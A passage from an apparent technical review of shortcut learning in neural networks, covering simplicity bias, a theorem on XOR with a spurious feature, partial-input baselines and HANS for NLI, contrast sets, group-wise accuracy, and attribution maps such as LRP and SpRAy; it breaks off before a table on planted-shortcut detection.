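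In another experiment, close to the worked example, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature right only 95% of the time and paired it with 7-slab features that were always right. After a search over learning rates and other settings, the networks scored 94 to 95% on new data and fell to 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. Without that feature, they would have scored 100%, so the unreliable cue lowered their accuracy by about five points even on data from the training distribution. Their training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the exceptions.

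Shah and colleagues placed handwritten zeros above photographs of cars, and handwritten ones above photographs of trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digits to tell the two classes apart, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicles were the only useful cue.

In these semi-synthetic datasets, the experimenters decide what counts as a feature and place each one in its own part of the input. Photographs are rarely divided like that, so the strength of the bias in natural images is less certain than the artificial results might suggest. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the reliance on such data to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

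### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that are often conflated when features are described by their size or simplicity. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability by amplifying a feature, as in the worked example, and by passing it through layers of random nonlinear functions that the network would have to undo.

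Some use of a shortcut can be statistically optimal when it adds information, so they measured each network against the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance here means how closely the network's answers follow the shortcut feature minus how closely they follow the core feature. When the core feature was right 90% of the time, the network could still rely more on a less predictive shortcut if that shortcut was amplified enough. This bias grew with the number of layers in the network.

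Linear models, however, showed little bias, and the paper's theoretical analysis finds none. This seems to conflict with the worked example, which is linear, but there the size of the spurious feature determines how fast its weight grows at first, not the rule the model finally reaches. In the nonlinear networks, amplification also changed the rule at the end of training. Hermann and colleagues call the bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, which is a strong claim because their proof covers very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations.

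In one experiment, ResNet-18, a common image network, classified pictures containing a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the label. When the two were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network favoured it even if it was less predictive. A background covers far more pixels than a bird does, so this may be one reason networks use backgrounds so readily.

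*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cues networks rely on when all are equally predictive. In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so a network could get every answer right from any one of them. When the researchers separated the cues in the test pictures, three very different architectures all relied on colour, with accuracy near 100% when the labels followed colour. Two of them scored 33.3%, chance level for three classes, when the labels followed any other cue. When the researchers excluded colour from the competing cues, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and gender over age, though less decisively.

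Scimeca and colleagues explain why networks prefer some cues to others by counting solutions. Many more settings of a network's weights implement a rule with a short description, such as "go by colour", than one with a long description, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. This account is compatible with gradient starvation, in which the result depends on which feature the network learns first. But under the counting account, a simple rule would have an advantage even if training picked at random from all the settings that fit the training data.

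The weak point of all these explanations is the concept of availability. If the only evidence that colour is available is that networks rely on it, availability can't explain why they do. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes availability as much harder to define mathematically than predictivity and lists several competing measures, including how well a simple linear classifier can read the feature from the network before training, how slowly the feature varies across inputs, and how short its description is. Each can be measured before the network comes to rely on a feature, which avoids the circularity, but the measures may disagree.

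*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that availability, when measured from the network's training behaviour, rises with the correlation between shortcut and label, so the measure does not separate availability from that correlation. It can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. In Waterbirds, the large number of landbirds acted as a shortcut and hid another shortcut.

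### Why larger models can do worse on the minority

Sagawa and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, found that making a model much larger than it needs to be to fit every training example can lower its average test error but raise its error on minority groups. This can happen even though a larger model has more room to represent a complicated core feature. They traced the effect to how much larger the majority groups are and how clean the spurious feature is compared with the core one. They also showed theoretically, for a linear model, that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples.

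Training on Waterbirds can favour the background because using it may leave fewer images to memorise than using the bird. A model that uses the background has to memorise the 240 training images where the background doesn't match the bird's class. Suppose the birds are recognisable in only 90% of the images, because some are small or look like species from the other class. A model that uses the bird then has to memorise the other 10%, or about 480 images. Either model can reach zero training error if it is large enough.

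If a developer gives the minority groups extra weight in the loss, a small model has to learn a rule that works for them, probably one based on the core feature, because it cannot memorise their examples. A large model can memorise those examples instead. Sagawa and colleagues found that this reweighting failed for overparameterised models, whereas discarding examples from the majority groups worked.

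The number of exceptions the network must memorise explains the difference between reweighting and subsampling. Reweighting leaves 240 exceptions to the background rule. If the developer instead keeps only 56 images from each of the four groups, to match the smallest, the background is wrong for 112 of the 224 remaining images and the bird is ambiguous in about 22. Relying on the bird then leaves fewer exceptions to memorise, but subsampling discards 95% of the training data.

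Larger models don't always rely more on spurious features. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. Larger size seems to hurt when few training examples contradict the shortcut, the core feature is noisy, and the model has enough capacity to memorise those examples.

### A theorem about XOR

Most proofs so far describe linear models or networks that behave almost like linear ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a two-layer nonlinear network from its random starting weights to the end of training. The network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a batch of examples instead of the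 whole dataset.

Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples (λ was 0.05 in the worked example). The remaining numbers are noise.

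Earlier work established how much training a network of this kind needs to learn XOR when there is no spurious feature. The theorem states that after the same amount of training with the spurious feature present, the network will almost certainly classify nearly all the ordinary examples correctly and nearly all the exceptions wrongly. Accuracy on the exceptions approaches zero as *d* grows, because the network repeats the third number.

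The proof divides training into phases:

1. At the start, each hidden unit counts towards either +1 or −1, and its weight on the spurious feature may have the wrong sign for this. Training corrects the signs within a short time.
2. The unit's input weight and output weight then reinforce each other, and the spurious feature grows exponentially. The XOR signal grows too, by a similar factor at each step, but it starts with a contribution smaller by a factor of √*d*. For 10,000 inputs, that is a hundredfold disadvantage.
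3. The network becomes confident about the ordinary examples. Their error signals shrink, and the growth of the XOR signal all but stops.

The last phase is gradient starvation again, but the network also suppresses XOR in a way that does not occur in logistic regression. A ReLU unit can learn XOR only if the first two numbers sometimes switch it on or off. Once the unit's weight on the third number, the spurious feature, is large, that number alone determines whether the unit is on, and the gradient towards XOR nearly vanishes.

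The theorem assumes small starting weights, new examples in every batch, and batches large enough that chance differences between them hardly matter. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. Exceptions must therefore become vanishingly rare, but most datasets have a fixed share of them.

The outcome can change when λ, the fraction of examples that are exceptions, stays constant. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised calculation for a single hidden unit, the spurious feature settles where the score equals log((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.05 this is 2.94, the value at which the spurious weight levelled off in the worked example. The exceptions then continue to produce error signals, and the XOR signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1%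 are, so a stronger spurious correlation delays learning of the core feature but does not prevent it.

In their simulations with 100 inputs and large enough λ, several hidden units switched to XOR around step 500. Other units kept the spurious feature, so the trained network contained two separate subnetworks, one for each rule.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) also found that a network trained on Colored MNIST learned the colour shortcut quickly, and that the digits became dominant only later. Their theory, however, predicts that SGD with small batches favours the core feature, while gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut. Different assumptions explain some of the apparent contradiction with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which applies only to batches large enough to behave almost like the full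 dataset. Li and colleagues also assume that a subnetwork for the core feature already exists early in training, which the XOR theorem rules out in all but very rare cases.

### Where in the network the shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the layers responsible for a shortcut. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the spurious feature carries no information, and a skewed version, in which it nearly always matches the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on clean Waterbirds images had an error rate of 2.1% on clean test images, compared with 18.2% when fine-tuned on a strongly skewed version. They wanted to know how much each part of the network contributes to this 16.1-point gap.

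To answer it, they divided each network into six blocks of layers and built hybrids. In a hybrid, the early blocks come from a network that learns from one version of the data, while the later blocks learn from the other version. The hybrid and the original network train side by side, from the same starting weights and on matching batches, so the only difference is whether a block learns from clean or skewed images. Two comparisons then give two metrics for the early blocks:

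- *Spurious feature encoding* is the error of the fully skewed network minus the error of a hybrid with clean early blocks and skewed later ones. It is large if the skewed early blocks made the shortcut easier to use.
- *Core feature forgetting* is the error of a hybrid with skewed early blocks and clean later ones, minus the error of the fully clean network. It is large if the later blocks cannot recover the intended rule even when they learn from clean data.

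The researchers extended the early part one block at a time to calculate each block's share of the gap for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds.

| Block | Encoding | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first layer) | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| 5 (final layer) | 0.4% | 67.0% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one. Encoding came before forgetting in all four architectures and all three datasets, but it was not always shallow. When the spurious feature was a digit stamped on the corner of a picture, a small vision transformer did 80% of its encoding in the second and third blocks. When it was the gender of a person whose hair colour the network had to classify, every architecture did most of its encoding in the fifth of the six blocks. A network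 seems to encode a shortcut at whichever depth can represent it.

### Never learned, or learned and not used?

The large share of forgetting in the final layer suggests that a network does learn the core feature, whereas gradient starvation and simplicity bias suggest that it may never do so. That share measures how much of the gap disappears when only the final layer is trained on clean images, on top of blocks trained only on skewed ones. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, replacing the final layer in this way would reduce the error rate from 18.2% to about 7.4%. Across all the architectures and datasets with a strong skew, it would close 67 to 88% of the gap. "Forgetting" is therefore a misleading name, because the information about the bird reaches the final layer largely intact but the layer gives it too little weight.

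These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, though, so they already had many features for recognising birds before they were trained on the skewed images. Starvation could prevent a network from learning a new feature without erasing one it already has. Shah and colleagues' networks were not pretrained. Their shuffling test shows only that the complex features did not influence the output. But they also prove that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on a simplified version of the data, the weights on the complex feature barely move from their starting values, so the network does not learn that feature.

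In the XOR model, when exceptions to the shortcut are vanishingly rare, the network does not learn the signal within the training period the theorem covers. With enough exceptions, some units learn the signal while others keep the shortcut. The Colored MNIST network falls between these outcomes, because it relied mostly on colour but used the digits a little.

Why training favours the shortcut depends on how often the shortcut fails during training, how hard the core feature is to learn from scratch, and whether pretraining has already supplied it. Most current models are pretrained, and datasets usually contain some exceptions to the shortcut, so these models have probably learned the core feature but underuse it. The success of methods that retrain only the last layer supports this explanation. Some shortcuts in multilingual translation appear late in training, after the model has learned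 to follow the intended cue, so the model can't be favouring them because it learned them first.

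## How do tests on data and behaviour reveal a shortcut?

The simplest tests for shortcuts need only examples, labels and a model's answers, so they apply equally to a small image classifier and a commercial language model whose weights are secret. Some of these tests show that a dataset contains a cue and others show that a particular model relies on it, and the two findings are easy to confuse.

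### Leaving out part of the input

Niven and Kao used a partial-input baseline when they trained BERT on warrants alone. To run this kind of test, the tester removes part of every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with chance. In NLI, testers usually remove the premise. Whether "The man is asleep" is true depends on what the premise says about him, so a model that sees only this hypothesis should do little better than one that always gives the most common label.

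Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test on SNLI and MultiNLI. SNLI's premises are captions of Flickr photographs, while MultiNLI's come from several genres, including fiction and telephone conversations. For both datasets, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The researchers' classifier, fastText, used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, plus short strings of letters for MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that also uses word order.

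| Test data | Always the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

To find the words that gave the labels away, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

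PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))]

This is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than by chance. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" indicated entailment, because crowdworkers made true statements by replacing "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with a more general word. "Tall", "sad" and "because" indicated a neutral hypothesis, which workers often wrote by adding a detail or a reason. Besides negation words, contradictions contained "sleeping", since a sleeping person can't be doing what the caption describes, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

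Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. Such words are too rare to explain the whole result, but hypothesis length also helped predict the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral.

Annotators may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions. SNLI's guidelines paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed hypothesis. Both "animals" and "outdoors" match words that were later found to predict entailment.

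High accuracy on part of the input proves that this part contains information about the label, at least in this dataset. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, points out that it does not identify the cue. The information may also be legitimate. In one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the task is to decide whether a participant in an event was sentient. Their network scored 86.6% without the premise, compared with 65.4% for the most common label. It correctly accepted that some experts were sentient and rejected the same claim about a campaign. These answers reflect knowledge about the world, although they bypass the comparison of two sentences that NLI is supposed to test.

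Partial-input baselines continue to expose cues in new benchmarks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines datasets in which a model has to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. The baseline uses only the position of each step and ignores what the agent did. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label is a convention that usually marks where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is often right. The best possible accuracy from position fell to nearly random when the paper scored only the failures with a confirmed step.

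None of this shows that a model given the full input uses the cue, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also notes. Gururangan and colleagues tried to address this by splitting the test sets into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The Decomposable Attention model, then among the better NLI systems, scored 92.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 69.4% on the Hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

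The difference fits that conclusion, but Easy examples may also be easier for a model that compares the sentences properly. The 69.4% score on Hard examples is evidence against complete reliance on the shortcut. Hard examples are those the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that had learned only the same rule would have scored 0% on them.

Similar scores on partial and full input do not prove that a model ignores the rest of the input. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. On the last two rounds, the language model RoBERTa scored 43.3% and 43.0% with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 42.6% and 41.5% with the hypothesis alone. On MultiNLI, the version given both sentences scored about 86% and the hypothesis-only version 52 to 55%, so the first had learned to use the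 premise but found the new test examples too hard.

### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

A dataset can contain a cue even if a baseline that sees only part of the input scores no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an example by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. If the premise contains A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. If the premise contains C or E, the same three words stand for the labels in a different order. Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so neither sentence's code word predicts the label on its own. A model that sees both sentences can classify every example correctly without understanding English. The cue is a combination of two features, like the XOR rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's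 theorem.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such combinations in the real SNLI data. A BERT classifier scored 70.10% with the hypothesis alone and 88.28% with both sentences. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, which closed 15% of the gap between the hypothesis-only score and perfect accuracy. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the noun is "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

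They treat the extra noun as useless to a human and the gain as a measure of hidden cues, which seems too strict for some examples. In one, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, so the noun provides some real evidence. The 4.5-point gain is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what this one combination contributes, and other combinations may contribute more.

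A baseline's failure rules out only the cues that its classifier could have learned from the part of the input it received. This limit matters when developers use baselines to filter data. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose developers selected wrong answers that fooled a set of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones. BERT, given the full input, still solved it easily.

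### Challenge sets and word overlap

A challenge set tests the model instead of the dataset. It consists of examples in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best-known one for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced it to test for word-overlap bias, the tendency to predict entailment when premise and hypothesis share many words, and non-entailment when they share few.

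Models can learn this bias from MultiNLI. Among its 392,702 training examples, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 entailed hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise, but only 261 such hypotheses with another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can learn to treat them as exceptions and still rely on word overlap in other cases.

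HANS covers three versions of the bias, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. Each is a special case of the one above it in the table. The team wrote ten sentence templates per heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. There are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. The last two columns show BERT's scores after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

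| Heuristic: the premise entails... | Example where it fails | BERT, entailment correct | BERT, non-entailment correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent: any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

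BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Its six HANS scores average about 55%, which alone would suggest guessing, but the scores for each label show that BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, but their scores were similar on both labels, at 75% for entailment and 77% for non-entailment. Three linguists averaged 97%.

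BERT's failure does not seem to come from an inability to represent grammar. It scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", but other research had found that the same pretrained model handles subject-verb agreement well. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% in all six categories.

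Even a perfect score can mean little if the model has trained on similar examples. A further experiment left some templates out of training and tested BERT on them. It scored 84% on non-entailed sentences beginning with adverbs such as "probably", but its score on entailed passive sentences fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. The extra data still included non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. HANS also tests only half of word-overlap bias. All its hypotheses consist of words from the premise, so a model could pass and still reject true hypotheses that use different words.

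Results from a single trained model are also weak evidence about an architecture. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MultiNLI, but from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap examples in HANS. For the same category, *UNMASK* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 9.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. A developer who compares two training methods with one run each could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

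### How much of the HANS failure is unfamiliar grammar?

A model that fails on HANS may be relying on word overlap, or it may not have learned the constructions in the test sentences. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with examples from the MultiNLI development set in which more than 80% of the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. A model relying on overlap would predict entailment in both sets, but the MultiNLI sentences resemble those in the training data.

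| Model | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI with high overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa could not have scored 93.6% on the MultiNLI examples if overlap alone determined its answers. Joshi and colleagues suggest that part of the failure on HANS comes from other features of its sentences, such as passives and adverbs of probability, which are rare in MultiNLI. A challenge set is therefore a poor measure of how much a shortcut lowers accuracy on ordinary data. On the MultiNLI examples, BERT's accuracy was 13.9 points lower for non-entailment than for entailment, and RoBERTa's was 3.5 points lower.

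The MultiNLI scores may overstate BERT's ability, though, because a model could get the high-overlap examples right by using another shortcut. About half of the contradicting examples that McCoy and colleagues found in the training set contain a negation that reveals the answer, and the high-overlap examples in the development set probably contain similar cues. Unfamiliar grammar also doesn't explain why BERT's errors were so one-sided. On passive sentences, BERT scored 100% when entailment was the correct label and 0% when it was not. The most plausible explanation of both results is that BERT falls back on overlap when it has not learned to use a construction, and that this seldom happens on MultiNLI.

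Joshi and colleagues trace the difficulty to a difference between two kinds of spurious feature. The name "Spielberg" in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. Negation, by contrast, is necessary but not sufficient, because its effect on the label depends on the rest of the sentence. They define the difference with two probabilities, each averaged over the contexts in which the feature could occur:

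- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

Necessity and sufficiency are both low for a director's name. For negation and word overlap, necessity is high and sufficiency is low. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap, but it also makes the hypothesis neutral. A good model should change its answer, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model used a shortcut.

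### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test of whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature is to edit only that feature. Any change in the model's answer is then an error. The complementary test keeps the suspected cue and edits the core feature so that the right answer changes. Test examples with small edits of this kind form a contrast set, and a model that relies on the cue will often repeat its old answer on them.

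Suppose a developer has 200 reviews calling Spielberg's new film brilliant, and a classifier labels all of them positive. She makes three more versions of each review: one with an unknown director's name in place of Spielberg's, one with "dull" in place of "brilliant", and one with both changes. The table gives invented counts of the reviews that the classifier labels positive in each version.

| | "brilliant" | "dull" |
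|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 200 | 60 |
| Unknown director | 170 | 15 |

A classifier that ignored the name would have the same counts in both rows, ideally 200 and 0. Changing only the name changed 30 predictions, or 15%. Changing only the adjective left 60 reviews positive that should have become negative. Those 60 errors alone don't show that the name was responsible, because the classifier may not have learned the word "dull". When both were changed, however, at most 15 of the 60 remained positive, so the name made the difference in at least 45. The name had more influence when the adjective contradicted it, so a developer who edited only the names in the original reviews would have underestimated the problem.

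If changing the name had changed no predictions, she could conclude only that the classifier did not need this name in these reviews. It might still rely on other directors' names, or recognise Spielberg from a film title elsewhere in the review. Edits can also unintentionally produce an odd phrase or a visible seam in a picture. A control edit that leaves the cue intact, such as replacing "new" with "latest", measures how many predictions change because of such side effects.

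Counting changed predictions is also better than comparing accuracy before and after an edit. If the edit turns 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 40 predictions changed.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, used such an edit to test LLaMA 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to choose among five diagnoses from an artificial patient history. Some histories included another person's early guess at the diagnosis, which added no clinical evidence. During training, this guess was right 70% of the time. The model scored 65.8% on test cases without a guess and 37.0% when the researchers added a misleading guess to cases with the same evidence and the same five options.

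The difference of 28.8 points is good evidence that the model used the guess, since nothing else in the case had changed. It does not show how often the model adopted the suggested diagnosis and how often the suggestion led it to a different wrong answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* similarly distinguishes following a cue from merely depending on it, and recommends measuring both accuracy and whether the answer changes with the cue. Following the guess was also reasonable during training, because the guess was right slightly more often than the model was without it.

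Edits can also show whether NLI models trained on both sentences ignore the premise, a question that hypothesis-only classifiers leave open. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed this use of edits. A tester can keep the hypothesis and rewrite the premise so that the correct label changes. A model that relies only on the hypothesis must then give the same answer as before.

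For a necessary feature such as negation, the tester has to keep the feature and change its context, as HANS does with overlap. Joshi and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the new context brings new words and constructions that the model may not have learned. Small edits reduce this problem but can't remove it.

### Accuracy by group

Group-wise accuracy, the measure used on Waterbirds, does not require editing the examples, but it needs labels for the cue. A short program can label text cues by counting shared words or searching for "not". Somebody has to record the background of a photograph or the hospital that took an X-ray, or train another model to predict it, and that model's errors put some examples in the wrong group.

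The groups that matter most are usually the smallest. Suppose a test set contains 58 examples that contradict a shortcut, and a model gets 46 of them right, an accuracy *p* of 79.3%. For a group of *n* examples, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.793 ± 1.96 × √(0.793 × 0.207/58) = 0.793 ± 0.104

The model's true accuracy in this group could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. With 5,000 examples, as HANS has for each heuristic and label, the margin of error would be 1.1 points instead of 10.4. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

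McCoy and colleagues found 58 examples in MultiNLI's entire training set that contradict the constituent heuristic. At the same rate, the development set of 9,815 examples would contain one or two. That is too few for any analysis by group to have exposed the heuristic, which is a good reason to build a challenge set despite its unfamiliar grammar.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low when groups are small, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups of 58 examples, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 75%. The confidence interval also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. The 100 BERT models differed by 50 points on a HANS category with 5,000 examples, where that choice gives a margin of error of at most 1.4 points.

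Even a large, well-measured gap between groups does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on MultiNLI examples with high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, balancing the labels so that overlap did not predict them. The model still did poorly on examples with low overlap, especially entailed ones. These often require world knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold, whereas entailment with high overlap may depend only on recognising a synonym. When the researchers instead grouped examples by an irrelevant feature, whether the hypothesis ended in two exclamation marks, a model trained on one group did about as well on the other.

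## Can a shortcut be found by looking inside the model or by automated search?

Challenge sets and edited examples test cues that researchers already suspect. To find others, they have mapped which parts of an input influence a model's answer, examined its internal activations, looked for what its errors have in common, and used language models to propose candidates.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the model's answer, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the picture. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, with each unit passing its share to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

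*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* in the layer below contributed to unit *j*. Suppose a "horse" output has a relevance of 10, and a unit that responds to lettering contributed 6 of it, a unit that responds to legs contributed 3, and a unit that responds to grass contributed 1. These units receive relevances of 6, 3 and 1, which they pass further down in the same way. The relevances of the pixels add up to the original score.

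Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that summarises small patterns of light and dark across the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Both models recognised horses accurately. LRP's map for the deep network highlighted the horse and its rider, but its map for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright watermark.

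The researchers edited pictures to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark. When they cut the watermark out of horse pictures, that classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The deep network in this experiment did not rely on the watermark, although the watermark has become a popular example of shortcut learning in deep networks.

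### Clustering the maps

Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, and a person may happen to pick pictures without the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of one class, such as "horse".
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to similar ones, and look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. This is spectral clustering.
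4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. With real maps, a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next indicates how many groups are well separated.
5. Look at some pictures from each group to see what they have in common.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The remaining two highlighted the watermark, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. SpRAy compares maps by where the relevance lies, which is probably why the watermark produced two groups. The paper describes this summary as produced without human interaction, but a person still has to recognise what each group shows.

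The stronger evidence for clustering comes from the deep network's "aeroplane" class, since the individual maps had already exposed the watermark. The network accepted only square images, so data preparation added padding at the borders. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. After clustering pointed to the borders, they changed the padding method and found that the change strongly affected the network's output.

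SpRAy suits watermarks and borders because they stay in roughly the same place from image to image. A cue that moves around the picture or overlaps the object is harder to separate by location, although computing relevance in a deeper layer can help. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that SpRAy performs poorly with complex features and very unequal groups.

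### Do the maps help someone who doesn't know the cue?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on models in which they had planted shortcuts. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers planted each shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the bone-age task, for example, only the pre-puberty X-rays had the tag.

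To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to the class in question and added the cue:

spurious score = P(model predicts the class with the cue | model predicted another class without it)

A model counted as defective if its score was above 0.85 and as clean if its scores for all cues and classes were below 0.1.

They then compared four kinds of gradient-based attribution map. The table shows each map's visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on an index where random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. All the test images here contained the tag.

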